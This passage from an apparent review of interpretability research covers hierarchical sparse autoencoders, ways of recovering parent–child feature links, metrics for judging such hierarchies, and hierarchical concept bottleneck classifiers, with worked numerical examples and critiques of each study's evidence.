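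Zhao and colleagues tested the method on three models that process both images and text, using four image collections. For each lower feature, they averaged numerical representations of the images that activated it most strongly, then measured how similar these averages were among siblings. Their design scored highest in all 12 combinations of model and collection. With Qwen3-VL on the COCO photo collection, its mean similarity was 0.980, compared with 0.461 for a Matryoshka SAE. Its median was 1.000, which suggests that siblings in a typical group respond to nearly the same images. Near-duplicate siblings score high on this measure, so a high score cannot show that a parent groups distinct special cases such as apple and pear.

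The steering experiment tests the groups more directly. The researchers chose ten upper-level concepts and 100 COCO images for each, then strengthened or suppressed all the lower features in a group. Another model judged whether the concept appeared in the image's description or disappeared from it.

| Features changed | Concept appeared | Concept removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| Random group of the same size | 10.8% | 12.4% |
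| Matched Matryoshka group | 40.7% | 25.2% |
| Best single feature in the group | 58.4% | 35.6% |
| Whole group | 67.8% | 40.5% |

The group worked better than its best feature, but that feature alone achieved most of the effect. The whole group still failed to remove the concept in about 60% of cases, so these groups often miss part of what the model uses to describe an object.

This design also depends on how the lower dictionary stores concepts. If its apple and pear features are merged with the fruit direction, the upper SAE can find what they share. If the lower dictionary instead has a separate "fruit" feature, and its apple and pear features store only what distinguishes each from fruit in general, those features may have nothing in common, leaving the upper SAE no basis for grouping them. Grouping by direction therefore works best on merged features, which H-SAE and Tree SAE are designed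 to avoid.

### Guarantees and what training has to learn

| Design | Guaranteed by construction | Left to learning |
|---|---|---|
| H-SAE | A child fires only with its parent | Whether parents are general and children related to them |
| Tree SAE | A child fires only with its parent | The same, and how many children each parent has |
| Matching Pursuit SAE | Each step leaves a remainder at a right angle to the feature just chosen | Whether general features come first, and which features are related |
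| Luo and colleagues' linked SAEs | Each linked child has one parent in the next smaller SAE | Whether the two fire together and can replace each other |
| Zhao and colleagues' two-level SAE | The upper SAE works on feature directions | Whether features with similar directions form a meaningful family |

None of the designs guarantees that a parent represents something more general than its child. In the gated designs, coverage is not useful evidence of this either. For example, a Tree SAE could link "Republican" to the time feature, and the gating rule would produce perfect coverage by keeping "Republican" inactive wherever the time feature was inactive. Checking such a link requires evidence that the gate does not produce, such as the probe in the reconstruction condition.

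The dictionary designs that record parent-child links give each child a single parent. A dictionary of this kind would need two apple features to place "apple" under both "edible fruit" and "pome", and nothing in it would show that both features represent the same concept.

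## Recovering a hierarchy from trained features and testing it

Most trained dictionaries have no parent–child links, and training a new one to get them takes a lot of compute. Researchers can instead look for links in a finished SAE by checking which features fire together or have similar written descriptions. This approach lets a feature have several parents. But most hierarchies recovered so far have only two levels, and parents often weaken as their children get stronger.

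### Links from features that fire together

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, trained a Matryoshka SAE with 8,192 features on CLIP's activations for small patches of images. For every pair of features, they then calculated

link strength = (child's total strength where both fire) / (child's total strength wherever it fires)

If the result was at least 0.75, the first feature became a parent of the second. This measure is activation coverage with more weight on patches where the child fires strongly. It still doesn't depend on how strongly the parent fires, so a link like the one from the time feature to "Republican" could pass.

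General concepts fire more often than specific ones, and this determines the direction of a link. If fruit fires on 1,000 patches and apple fires on 200 of those, with every activation equally strong, the link strength is 1 with fruit as the parent and 0.2 with apple as the parent. Two features that nearly always fire together exceed the threshold in both directions, so the threshold alone would make each the parent of the other.

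Using patches instead of whole images removes some false links. Most pictures of cows also show a field, so in whole images "field" would look like a parent of "cow". On the patches that show the cow itself, "field" should mostly be inactive.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had already used co-occurrence to build "feature families". It keeps a maximum spanning tree, the strongest set of links that joins the features without forming a loop. If food, fruit and apple are all linked to each other, the tree drops the weakest link, which could be the one between fruit and apple.

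Grandien and colleagues used the link strength from *CFM* with a stricter threshold of 0.9 and added several clean-up steps. They ignored features that fired on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images, because ratios based on so few cases are unreliable. They deleted isolated groups whose top feature had fewer than five features below it. They also deleted any feature whose children made up 5% or more of the dictionary (about 307 of 6,144 features), since such a feature usually fires on almost everything and means nothing. They then removed shortcuts, such as a direct link from food to apple. The 5% limit could also delete a meaningful but very broad concept, such as "outdoors", and with it the top of a hierarchy. But in their tests, leaving the limit out mostly made the standard SAE's graph larger and its features less coherent.

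### How people and a model judged the links

To check the links, Wittenmayer and colleagues showed five people the strongest images for 990 linked pairs of features and 110 unlinked pairs, and asked them to rate how related each pair was from 1 to 5. They rated most linked pairs as mostly or fully related.

The unlinked pairs are a weak baseline because the researchers excluded anyone who rated one above 3, which guaranteed that these pairs scored low. They did this to remove careless raters, which left 158 people. The question also didn't ask which concept was more general, so closely related concepts such as apples and pears could score high even though neither is the other's parent.

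The researchers separately tested whether the links point the right way by showing 1,000 linked pairs of features to GPT-5.5. It identified a recognisable concept in both features for 727 pairs, and a clear parent and child in 376 of those. Its answer matched the graph in 300 of the 376 pairs, or 80%, compared with the 50% expected by chance. But those 300 are only 30% of the pairs sampled, and GPT-5.5 found no clear direction in the other 351 pairs with recognisable concepts. Some of those 351 links may still be correct, because the researchers showed GPT-5.5 only five images per feature. If the five strongest images for "fruit" all show apples, nobody could tell from them that the feature is more general than "apple".

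Wittenmayer and colleagues also use the links to name features. Since CLIP represents words as well as images, a feature's name can be the word closest to its decoder direction. That fails for many specific features in a Matryoshka SAE, because their directions contain only what the general features leave out, and no word means "apple minus fruit". They therefore add the parents' directions to the child's before looking for the closest word. This gives better names when the links are right, but a wrong parent makes the child's name more like its own, so the wrong link looks convincing. Judging links from images, as the raters did, avoids this problem.

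### Links from written descriptions

Another approach compares descriptions of features rather than when they fire. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, present Concept Explorer, an interactive map of an SAE's features. For each of 36,864 features from the small language model SmolLM2, they collected the 16 contexts where it fired most strongly and had GPT-5 mini write a short description. A text model then turned each description into a vector, so similar descriptions have similar vectors.

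A method called HUMAP builds the levels by linking each description to its nearest neighbours and taking random walks along the links. The features that the walks visit most often become landmarks, which form the next, coarser level. Each landmark represents the features around it, and selecting it shows them in more detail on the level below. In one example, a landmark for symbols and markers expands into 20 features, with programming tokens in one area and list separators in another.

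A landmark is one of the original features, so a coarser level of the map contains fewer features but not necessarily more general ones. For example, the landmark for a region of fruit features could be "apple". *ConceptViz* (2025) instead divides features into 10, 30 or 90 clusters and summarizes each cluster by treating all its feature descriptions as one document. The summary describes a group of features and may not match any concept in the model.

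Both systems inherit mistakes in the descriptions. In Concept Explorer, the prompt for GPT-5 mini used double angle brackets to mark the word where a feature fired. Several of the resulting descriptions include these brackets as something the feature responds to, and one area of the map contains "placeholder markers" of this kind, probably at least partly because of the prompt. Marcílio-Jr and Eler show that the map can lead a person to rare features, such as one for dashes and list markers, but they used only one dictionary and did not test the map with users.

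Grouping features by description is useful for browsing because it brings together features that never fire on the same input, such as apple and pear. For the same reason, it doesn't establish that "fruit" fires when "apple" does. Replacing one with the other in an explanation requires checking their firing patterns.

### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Until recently, each new method came with its own test, so it was hard to compare them. Grandien and colleagues drew up seven requirements that any concept hierarchy should meet:

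- **Interpretability:** each feature stands for a concept that a person can recognise.
- **Abstractness:** a parent is more general than its child.
- **Sibling similarity:** the children of one parent have something in common.
- **Activation implication:** when the child fires, so does the parent.
- **Activation dominance:** when both fire, the parent is usually at least as strong as the child.
- **Frequent refinement:** when the parent fires, at least one of its children often does too.
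- **Conditional correlation:** the parent gets stronger as its children do.

They score the last four from the features' strengths. With p for the parent's strength and c for the child's, the scores are

implication = share of inputs with c > 0 where p > 0

dominance = share of inputs with c > 0 and p > 0 where p ≥ c

refinement = share of inputs with p > 0 where at least one child fires

correlation = rank correlation of p with the strongest child's strength, on inputs where at least one child fires

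A rank correlation is 1 if both numbers always rise together and −1 if one always falls as the other rises. Refinement doesn't have to reach 1, because a picture of a plum should activate "fruit" even if no feature for plums exists.

The first three requirements concern meaning, which is harder to measure. Grandien and colleagues use the similarity between images' embeddings, the vectors that an image model computes for them. A feature's coherence is

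coherence = (sum of aᵢaⱼ × cos(eᵢ, eⱼ)) / (sum of aᵢaⱼ)

where the sums run over pairs of images, aᵢ is the feature's strength on image i, and eᵢ is that image's embedding. A feature that fires only on green apples has high coherence, and one that fires on all food has lower coherence. The abstractness score is the share of links in which the parent is less coherent than the child. For sibling similarity, they average the embeddings of each child's 20 strongest images and compare the averages.

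On ImageNet's class hierarchy, where the right answer is known, the parent scored as less coherent than the child in 94% of links. This is an easy case, because an ImageNet parent class is all of its children's images combined, and a mixed collection is nearly always less uniform than its parts. A trained feature can also have low coherence because it is meaningless, and it then gets scored as general.

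### The scores on ten inputs

Suppose an SAE has a fruit feature and two possible children, apple and pear, with these strengths:

| Input | Fruit | Apple | Pear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Apple | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 2. Apple | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 3. Apple | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 4. Apple | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 5. Pear | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 6. Pear | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 7. Pear | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 8. Plum | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Plum | 3 | 0 | 0 |
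| 10. Bread | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fruit fires on every apple, so the link strength for apple is 20/20 = 1 and apple becomes a child of fruit. For pear it is 1/(1 + 4 + 5) = 0.1, so pear gets no link. (The rule against small groups would delete this whole graph, but it doesn't matter here.)

Activation implication is 4/4 = 1 for apple and 1/3 for pear. The graph still scores 1, because the threshold removed the link to pear, the pair with hard absorption, before the test began. A high implication score for a graph built from co-activation therefore mainly shows that the links also hold on new data, which is why Grandien and colleagues used separate images for building and scoring. Measuring how much absorption an SAE has also requires knowing which links are missing.

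Fruit fires on seven inputs, and apple fires on four of those, so refinement is 4/7, or 0.57. It would be 5/7, or 0.71, if pear were linked.

The apples show soft absorption. The correlation is −1, and dominance is only 2/4 because the apple feature is stronger than the fruit feature on inputs 3 and 4. A person who looked only at the fruit feature would conclude that the fourth input is less of a fruit than the first.

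This distinction may not exist in the model itself. As before, let f be the fruit direction and a the step from fruit to apple, and suppose the apple feature's decoder direction is a + 0.5f. On input 1, the two features together contribute 7f + 2(a + 0.5f) = 8f + 2a. On input 4, they contribute 4f + 8(a + 0.5f) = 8f + 8a. The total coefficient of f is 8 on all four apple inputs, but on input 4 half of it comes from the apple feature, so suppressing the fruit feature there would remove only half of the f component.

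A negative correlation doesn't always mean that the child has taken over part of the parent's direction. If a model's embeddings all have about the same length, a stronger apple component tends to make the other components, including fruit, weaker. Dominance isn't conclusive either, since a child that only adds a step to its parent can be the stronger of the two if the step is long. Identifying soft absorption with more confidence would also require checking whether the child's decoder direction contains the parent's.

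### Six kinds of SAE compared

Grandien and colleagues trained six kinds of SAE on images, each with about 6,144 features and, in the tests, 64 active features per input. They used embeddings of whole images from CLIP and from DINOv2, which learned from images without any text, and activations for image patches from Gemma-4 E2B, a Google model that handles both images and text. Five of the designs have already come up: a standard SAE that keeps the strongest features, the two kinds of Matryoshka SAE, the H-SAE and the MP-SAE. The sixth, EWG-SAE, divides the dictionary into separate groups with different sparsity penalties. The H-SAE has its own links, and the researchers built graphs for the rest. These are the results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs:

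| SAE | Features in graph | Links | Parents | Deepest level | Features at level 3 or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2,120 | 3,011 | 225 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2,641 | 168 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 1,683 | 99 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested by active features | 3,341 | 6,170 | 1,372 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 361 | 2.0 | 0 |
| MP-SAE | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

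The standard SAE does surprisingly well, considering that nothing in its training encourages a hierarchy. About a third of its features are in the graph, parents are usually more general than their children, and siblings are similar. Its weakness is that parents seldom fire together with any of their children, and how strongly they fire is poorly matched. EWG-SAE is no better.

The Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries scored better on firing patterns but close to chance on abstractness. This can be compatible with its very low absorption in the first-letter test, which measures whether a known general concept is still active on its special cases, while the abstractness score measures whether the parents in a recovered graph are more general than their children. Grandien and colleagues suggest that nesting the dictionaries reduces absorption but leaves mostly general features firing together,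 so even the children in the graph are general.

Only the Matryoshka SAE nested by number of active features produced a hierarchy with many features below the second level. Its parent features also fired with their children more often. Even the shortest reconstruction in this experiment used 64 features, so "fruit" could be active alongside "apple". The earlier calculation, which suggested that nesting by active features favours absorption, compared one-feature explanations with two-feature ones.

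Some of the extra depth is probably repetition. About 1,700 of this SAE's features, or about half of those in its graph, have a sibling that fires with them on more than half of the images where either one fires. Near-duplicates easily pass the test for a link, since each usually fires when the other does. Coherence also rises clearly from the first level to the second but hardly changes below that. The top two levels are therefore better evidence of a hierarchy than the depth of nearly six.

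Soft absorption appeared in every SAE with a graph. The average correlation between parents and their strongest children was above zero, but each design had a substantial number of families where it was negative. Neither kind of nesting nor the H-SAE's built-in links prevented this. Grandien and colleagues suspect that the pressure for sparsity causes it, and suggest that a less sparse SAE with consistent parents may be more useful than a sparser one without them.

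### "Pool", "egg" and what similarity misses

One of the recovered families has the parent "pool", with children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. Swimming pools and billiard tables look different, but CLIP learned from images with captions, and the captions use the same word for both. The link may well be faithful to CLIP, and it would be useful to someone who wants to know how CLIP confuses things. But "pool" fails as a coarser explanation, because the reader can't tell from it whether the picture shows water.

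The scores can't detect this problem because they measure similarity with the embeddings of the model under study, and CLIP's embeddings already place the two kinds of pool close together. Another measure of similarity could give a different result. *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (2026) extracts hierarchies from models like CLIP and compares them with human classifications. It finds that the text half of such a model gives hierarchies that are more plausible to people, even though the image half classifies pictures more accurately.

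Another family has a bird feature at the top, a chicken feature below it, and rooster, hen and egg features below that. When a picture shows an egg, the egg feature can reasonably be stronger than the chicken feature, because the egg may have come from some other bird. Grandien and colleagues therefore expect dominance and correlation to hold on average but not on every input. The family also mixes two kinds of link, since a hen is a kind of chicken but an egg is not. It also includes angels, presumably because they have wings.

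Other families have no sensible interpretation. One parent feature, automatically named "asheville", fires mainly on birds against an open sky and has children for the moon, plants and birds. Features like these are probably linked because they occur in the same pictures. The CLIP and DINOv2 graphs are prone to such links because they use whole images, where "field" and "cow" fire together. The Gemma-4 graphs use patches but were also mostly shallow, so whole-image links are not the only reason deep hierarchies are rare.

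### Results that depend on how the graph was built

The MP-SAE's graph was empty because its step-by-step encoder seldom picks both a general feature and a similar specific one, so a method that links features that fire together finds no links. The features could still be related. When Grandien and colleagues linked features by masked cosine similarity, which compares how strongly two features fire instead of only whether they do, about 500 of the MP-SAE's features entered the graph. The hierarchy was still poor, since the parent was more general than the child in only 3% of links and fired on only 12% of the inputs where the child did.

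For the other SAEs, changing the method mattered less. A higher threshold gave smaller graphs and changed the implication and correlation scores, but the designs kept roughly the same order. Masked cosine similarity weakened the firing scores without changing the main trends. The comparison between designs is therefore fairly robust, but a graph's size and exact links depend on the method. If "apple" has no parent in such a graph, the SAE may still have a feature for fruit. That feature may fire on only 85% of apples and miss the threshold, or the clean-up may have deleted it.

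### Why the explicit hierarchy did badly

The H-SAE was the only design compared that had built-in links, so it avoids the problems of constructing a graph. Its parents nearly always fire with a child. But the children's coherence was close to that of random images, and the abstractness score was near zero, so parents were almost always more coherent than their children. One parent responds to kitchens and living rooms, but its children have no visible connection to either.

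Grandien and colleagues attribute a score near zero to children that represent no clear concept, rather than to a hierarchy turned upside down. This fits how the score works, because a parent's coherence gives most weight to the images where it fires most strongly, which tend to be its clearest cases. A child that fired on a random selection of its parent's images would include more of the unclear ones and be less coherent.

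These results are compatible with the sensible families and lower absorption that Muchane and colleagues found in H-SAEs trained on a language model. The families are examples, and an SAE with thousands of parents can have many sensible families even if its average child is incoherent. Their tests on first letters and translations did not measure whether children represent clear concepts. Grandien and colleagues measured this across all families, but only on images.

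Their H-SAE was also small. It had 361 parents, with 32 active on each input, so an average parent fired on about 9% of inputs. The Gemma-4 version in the comparison was trained on 14 million activations from 50,000 images, while Muchane and colleagues used a billion activations. Either the small size or the smaller amount of data could have made the child features worse, and the comparison did not vary either one. The result is good evidence that built-in links do not by themselves produce meaningful families. It is much weaker evidence about large H-SAEs trained on text. Testing those would require the same scores computed with text embeddings instead of image embeddings.

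## Classifiers that predict through general and specific concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts and then predicts the answer from them alone, so it has to use those concepts. By contrast, a finished model may not use the concepts that an SAE finds in it. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the bottleneck design. Researchers have since added general and specific levels to it, partly so that people can label only the general concepts and still read and correct the specific ones. Most of these models lose little accuracy, but correcting one concept can have the wrong effect on related ones.

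### Correcting a concept

Suppose a classifier identifies a recipe from a picture of ingredients in a kitchen. It predicts 0.9 for "contains fruit" but only 0.1 for "contains milk", because a bowl hides the milk. The last step is usually a weighted sum for each possible answer, such as:

fruit salad = 2 × fruit − 2 × milk

smoothie = fruit + 2 × milk

The scores are 1.6 and 1.1, so the answer is fruit salad. If a person who knows about the milk sets that concept to 1, the scores become −0.2 and 2.9, and the answer changes to smoothie. This correction is called a concept intervention. Koh and colleagues found that interventions can improve accuracy substantially. They also note that interventions don't change the answer in a model that predicts concepts alongside its answer, because the answer doesn't depend on the predicted concepts.

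The original design needs a label for every concept on every training image. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) introduces PseudoKitchens, a set of computer-generated kitchen images with 10 recipes and 29 ingredients. A flat bottleneck that covers every ingredient needs 290,000 yes-or-no labels for the 10,000 training images. Grouping the five fruits, the five vegetables and the two kinds of pasta reduces this to 200,000, but the explanation can no longer distinguish apples from pears.

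### Limiting which concepts count

CLIP can score an image against any written description, so a classifier can use its scores without needing concept labels. But *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) explains that long lists of these scores suffer from information leakage, where a classifier uses information that the concepts' names don't describe. For example, it might recognise cats from an image's scores for "body paint" and "doors".

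For example, suppose an image has the embedding (2, 0.5), and the directions for "doors" and "body paint" are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The scores are 2.5 and 1.5. Half their sum is 2 and half their difference is 0.5, so weighted sums of the scores can recover the whole embedding, whatever the concepts are called. In general, a linear classifier loses no information once it has as many independent concepts as the embedding has numbers. Even randomly chosen concepts then give high accuracy, but the explanation means very little.

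A hierarchy can limit which concepts contribute to each prediction. Panousis, Ienco and Marcos (2023) presented an early version of this approach in *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model compares the whole image with general concepts and small patches of it with specific ones. A specific concept can contribute only if it belongs to a general concept that is active. For example, if "apple" is active but "carrot" is not, "has a stem" might contribute but "has feathery leaves" would not.

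With this link, the patch-level classifier's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 58.2% to 78.5%. But the general concepts were the names of the classes themselves, so some of the improvement may have come from the whole-image level, which had already nearly identified the answer. The filter was also loose, with an average of 27% of the 1,000 class names active on each image. On bird photographs, Panousis and colleagues compared the chosen attributes with people's labels for the same image. Of the attributes in either list, 17.6% were in both, compared with 9.5% for a flat model.

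Wang and Paschke instead arrange the classes in a tree and give each branching point its own short list of concepts. The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, multiplied by a learned constant for that class. If the model gives "fruit" 0.9 and then "apple" 0.7 among fruits, the product for apple is 0.63. Concepts used to separate vehicles from one another have almost no influence on the choice between fruits. The model was as accurate as flat bottlenecks and used fewer concepts per prediction. However, a mistake near the top of the tree is hard to correct lower down. If "fruit" gets only 0.2, the product for apple can't exceed 0.2, however strong the evidence for an apple is.

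### Finding specific concepts with general labels

A concept embedding model represents each concept with vectors instead of a single number. For "contains fruit", it computes one vector c⁺ for fruit being present and another, c⁻, for fruit being absent. If the predicted probability is p, the classifier receives

c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

The extra numbers can greatly improve accuracy. In one test by Hill and colleagues, the task was to add two handwritten digits from 0 to 6, and the only labelled concepts were whether each digit was greater than three. Someone who knew only those two facts could guess the right sum for at most 13 of the 49 pairs of digits, or 27%. A plain bottleneck reached 23%, while a concept embedding model reached 92%. Its vectors must therefore carry information about which digit is present, beyond whether it is greater than three.

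This is a form of leakage, and it may weaken interventions. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) found that, on bird images, replacing predicted concepts with the correct ones helped a concept embedding model less than it helped a plain bottleneck model. This is consistent with the classifier partly bypassing its named concepts, though a model that starts out more accurate also has less to gain.

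Hill and colleagues use the extra information in a method called Concept Splitting. They first train a concept embedding model on general labels and collect its vectors for a concept such as "contains vegetables". They divide the vectors according to whether the model predicted that vegetables were present, and train a separate SAE on each group. Each SAE feature becomes a possible sub-concept, and the images where it fires become its positive examples, so no one has to label sub-concepts such as onions or carrots.

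Features from the first group are positive sub-concepts, which can be present only when the parent is, and those from the second group are negative sub-concepts, which can be present only when the parent is absent. If the parent is "the digit is greater than three", then "the digit is 5" is a positive sub-concept. "The digit is 2" is a negative one because it is a special case of the parent's opposite, "the digit is three or less".

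The method provides far more features than are useful. Each vector has only 16 numbers, but each SAE has 12,288 features, with about 32 active at a time. Because there are more active features than numbers to reconstruct, sparsity does little to make each feature represent one clear concept.

To choose among the features, Hill and colleagues used labels for specific concepts that they had kept out of the first model's training. They matched each concept to the feature that predicted it best, if the match was good enough, and left unmatched features out of both the scores and the final model's training. The results therefore show that some features capture useful sub-concepts, but not that a typical feature is meaningful. The selection also relied on the specific labels that the method is meant to make unnecessary. Without them, a person would have to look at example images for many features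 and decide which to keep.

### How the parent gets its probability

The final model, a hierarchical concept embedding model (HiCEM), is trained on both the general labels and the discovered ones. It computes a parent's probability from its sub-concepts:

p = ½ (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

Here p⁺ is the probability of the most likely positive sub-concept and p⁻ is that of the most likely negative one. Suppose the model gives the digit 5 a probability of 0.8, the digit 2 a probability of 0.3, and every other digit a lower probability. For the concept "greater than three", p⁺ is 0.8 and p⁻ is 0.3, so the two estimates are 0.8 and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, and their average is 0.75.

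The parent is now slightly less likely than its child, which is inconsistent because every 5 is greater than three. The gap grows if the probability for the digit 2 rises to 0.9, since the parent then falls to ½ (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.45. The explanation would then list "5" as present and "greater than three" as absent. Averaging uses each side to correct the other, but it doesn't guarantee that a parent is active whenever its child is.

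The formula also assumes that the list of sub-concepts is complete. If "contains fruit" has only apple and pear as positive sub-concepts, and both get 0.05 on a picture of a pineapple, the parent can't exceed ½ (0.05 + 1), or about 0.53. Because the picture is labeled as containing fruit, training may raise the score for "apple" or "pear" on pineapples. This could make the general prediction correct but a specific one wrong.

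### Accuracy and the user study

Hill and colleagues compared the models on six datasets. For the discovered sub-concepts, they reported the AUC, which is the probability that a random image with the sub-concept gets a higher score than a random image without it. Scoring images at random would give an AUC of about 0.5.

| Dataset and task | Plain bottleneck | Concept embedding model | HiCEM | AUC of HiCEM's sub-concepts |
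|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-ADD, adding two digits | 23% | 92% | 92% | 0.93 |
| SHAPES, naming a shape and its colours | 78% | 89% | 87% | 0.93 |
| CUB, 200 bird species | 65% | 76% | 74% | 0.85 |
| AwA2, 50 animals | 97% | 98% | 98% | 0.88 |
| PseudoKitchens, 10 recipes | 66% | 66% | 65% | 0.88 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 77% | 79% | 78% | – |

HiCEM was at most two percentage points less accurate than the concept embedding model it replaced. Training HiCEM without the discovered labels lowered its AUC on every dataset, to between 0.73 and 0.88, so the labels help. But on the bird images, a concept embedding model with the same sub-concepts in a flat list reached 79% accuracy, five points more than HiCEM. Nearly all of the accuracy benefit from the extra detail was therefore available without a hierarchy.

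ImageNet has no labels for such specific concepts, so Hill and colleagues asked 20 people whether selected sub-concepts were examples of their parents. A program had named each sub-concept by choosing the best match from 20,000 common English words. The participants accepted 67.9% of these names, compared with 4.0% of randomly chosen words. However, 7.3 percentage points of that came from the answer "they are the same", which means the sub-concept added no detail, so only 60.6% of the answers confirmed a true special case. Random words are also an easy baseline, because words merely related to the parent could be accepted much more often.

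Participants also judged whether images labeled with a sub-concept matched its name. They said yes for 54.8% of these images and 0.9% of random images. Explanations would therefore often include a specific concept that the image doesn't appear to show. The results don't show whether the feature or its automatically generated name was at fault. The participants were mostly students and colleagues of the researchers, along with friends and family.

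### What happens to related concepts

A HiCEM lets a person correct either a general concept or a specific one. Corrections to general concepts worked as well as in the original model. Corrections to discovered sub-concepts usually improved accuracy, though some had no effect or made it slightly worse. On the bird and kitchen images, sub-concept corrections helped more than in the flat version.

When a person confirms a positive sub-concept, the HiCEM sets it to 1, turns on its parent and sets all its positive siblings to 0. This makes sense for digits, since one digit can't be both 5 and 6. It doesn't make sense for vegetables. Suppose a picture shows onions and carrots, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The parent's "present" vector is the sum of the sub-concepts' vectors, weighted by their probabilities:

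vegetables present = 0.9 × onion + 0.8 × carrot

If a person confirms the onions, it becomes just the onion vector, so a correct confirmation removes correct information about carrots. Confirming the carrots next would remove the onions. PseudoKitchens often combines several vegetables in one recipe, so the higher average accuracy after corrections on these images may hide cases where the rule does harm. A simple fix would be to change sibling concepts only when people know they exclude each other.

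Hill and colleagues also tested a clustering method that puts each image in exactly one group, so its sub-concepts exclude each other. Its AUC was higher on the bird images (0.90 compared with 0.85), where most sub-concepts are colours of a particular body part, and slightly lower on the kitchen images (0.86 compared with 0.88). Both differences are in the expected direction, but the two methods matched sub-concepts to labels differently, and the kitchen difference is within the variation between runs.

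Corrections should also pass from parents to children. In a flat model, someone can switch off "animal" while "dog" remains active. Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, prevent this with embeddings in hyperbolic space, a curved space with enough room for trees that branch many times. Each concept has a cone around its direction, and an image activates the concept if it falls inside the cone, with some tolerance. General concepts lie closer to the centre and have wider cones. At their settings, the angle from the middle of a cone to its edge is

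angle = arcsin(0.253 / distance from the centre)

This gives about 70° at a distance of 0.27 and 30° at 0.5. A concept counts as a descendant of another if its direction falls inside the other's cone, so switching off "animal" also switches off "dog". Since cones can overlap, "apple" can have two parents.

Uyterlinde and colleagues use 10,000 pairs of WordNet concepts to adjust how strictly the rule applies. The underlying correlation is 0.73, so the rule will miss some descendants and include some unrelated concepts. Passing a correction down is right for is-a links, since a picture without fruit has no apples, but it can be wrong for looser links, such as the one from tennis to racket.

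### Adding a third level

The same three researchers extend HiCEM to more levels in *Digging Deeper*. They replace the SAE with a version of H-SAE, so one round of training finds sub-concepts and the sub-concepts within them. To test it, they changed the kitchen recipes to depend on varieties of apple, potato and pepper. An apple crumble needs one kind of apple and a salad uses the others, but the general label was still only "contains fruit".

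The method recovered most of the varieties. The average AUC was 0.80 for ingredients such as apples and 0.79 for varieties such as green apples, so the AUC barely fell with the added level. As before, the averages include only concepts that the researchers could match to known labels. Recipe accuracy was 58%, compared with 57% for a HiCEM and 60% for a plain bottleneck.

The deeper model, Deep-HiCEM, computes a parent's probability directly from its two initial vectors instead of averaging the sub-concepts' probabilities, so an unlisted fruit no longer limits the probability of "contains fruit". But this also removes the formula that tied a parent's probability to its children's, and a child can still be more likely than its parent. Correcting some discovered concepts reduced recipe accuracy, especially on the new kitchen images. The researchers suspect errors or biases in the discovered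 labels. Until the cause is known, users can't assume that correcting a specific concept will improve the answer.

### General and specific answers

The hierarchical models by Hill and colleagues give one answer and explain it with concepts at several levels. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents HIL-CBM, a model that gives two answers, such as "dog" and "Tibetan mastiff", each with its own list of concepts. HIL-CBM has no level more general than "dog", such as "animal". Many properties that animals share, such as breathing, are hard to see in a picture.

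Xie and colleagues didn't need human labels for the concepts. For most datasets, they asked GPT-4 to group the classes, which reduced ImageNet's 1,000 classes to 61 general ones. Language models listed features for recognising each class, and CLIP provided the scores for training the two concept layers. One added loss encourages both layers to use the same regions of an image. Another encourages the general and specific class predictions to agree, so that "golden retriever" doesn't appear with "cat".

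On ImageNet, HIL-CBM identified the specific class 75.5% of the time, compared with 72.0% for LF-CBM, a flat model that also uses concepts from a language model. The improvement came from the additional losses that train HIL-CBM's two levels to agree, mostly from the loss on the answers. Without these losses, HIL-CBM also reached only 72.0%. The larger number of concepts doesn't explain the gain, since LF-CBM reached only 72.1% when given as many concepts as both levels of HIL-CBM combined.

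The general and specific answers still disagree fairly often. On ImageNet, the specific answer belonged to the predicted general class only 84.4% of the time. The predicted general class was correct for 81.5% of images, while the general class of the specific answer was correct for 87.8%. So when the two answers conflicted, the specific one was more often right about the general class, even though a person might expect to trust "dog" more than "Tibetan mastiff".

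To test whether people prefer the two-level explanations, Xie and colleagues showed 50 online participants explanations for 35 ImageNet images. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated HIL-CBM's explanations 3.39 on average for helping them understand the classification, compared with 2.85 for LF-CBM's. For accuracy of the explanations, the averages were 3.38 and 2.84. The difference is consistent but moderate, and it may not come from the hierarchy. The two models also differ in accuracy and in which concepts they use, and the study didn't include a flat explanation from HIL-CBM. The ratings don't measure whether participants could use the explanations to predict or correct the model.

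Xie and colleagues also describe how to correct errors by starting with the general answer. If both answers are wrong, a person corrects the general one, and the model then considers only specific classes within it. If only the specific answer is wrong, the person changes the weight of a concept. In one example, the concept "a bell" led the model to answer "church" for a picture of a bell tower, so they reduced the concept's weight for "church" and increased it for "bell tower". Unlike a concept intervention, changing a weight also changes the model's answers on other images, and could create new mistakes on churches with visible bells. The paper gives examples of both procedures but doesn't measure how often they work.

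### Building a lattice from a table

All the hierarchies above involve some judgement about which concepts belong together. Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics, instead derives a hierarchy from a table of objects and their attributes. Consider this one:

| | food | fruit | green |
|---|---|---|---|
| green apple | yes | yes | yes |
| banana | yes | yes | no |
| leek | yes | no | yes |
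| carrot | yes | no | no |

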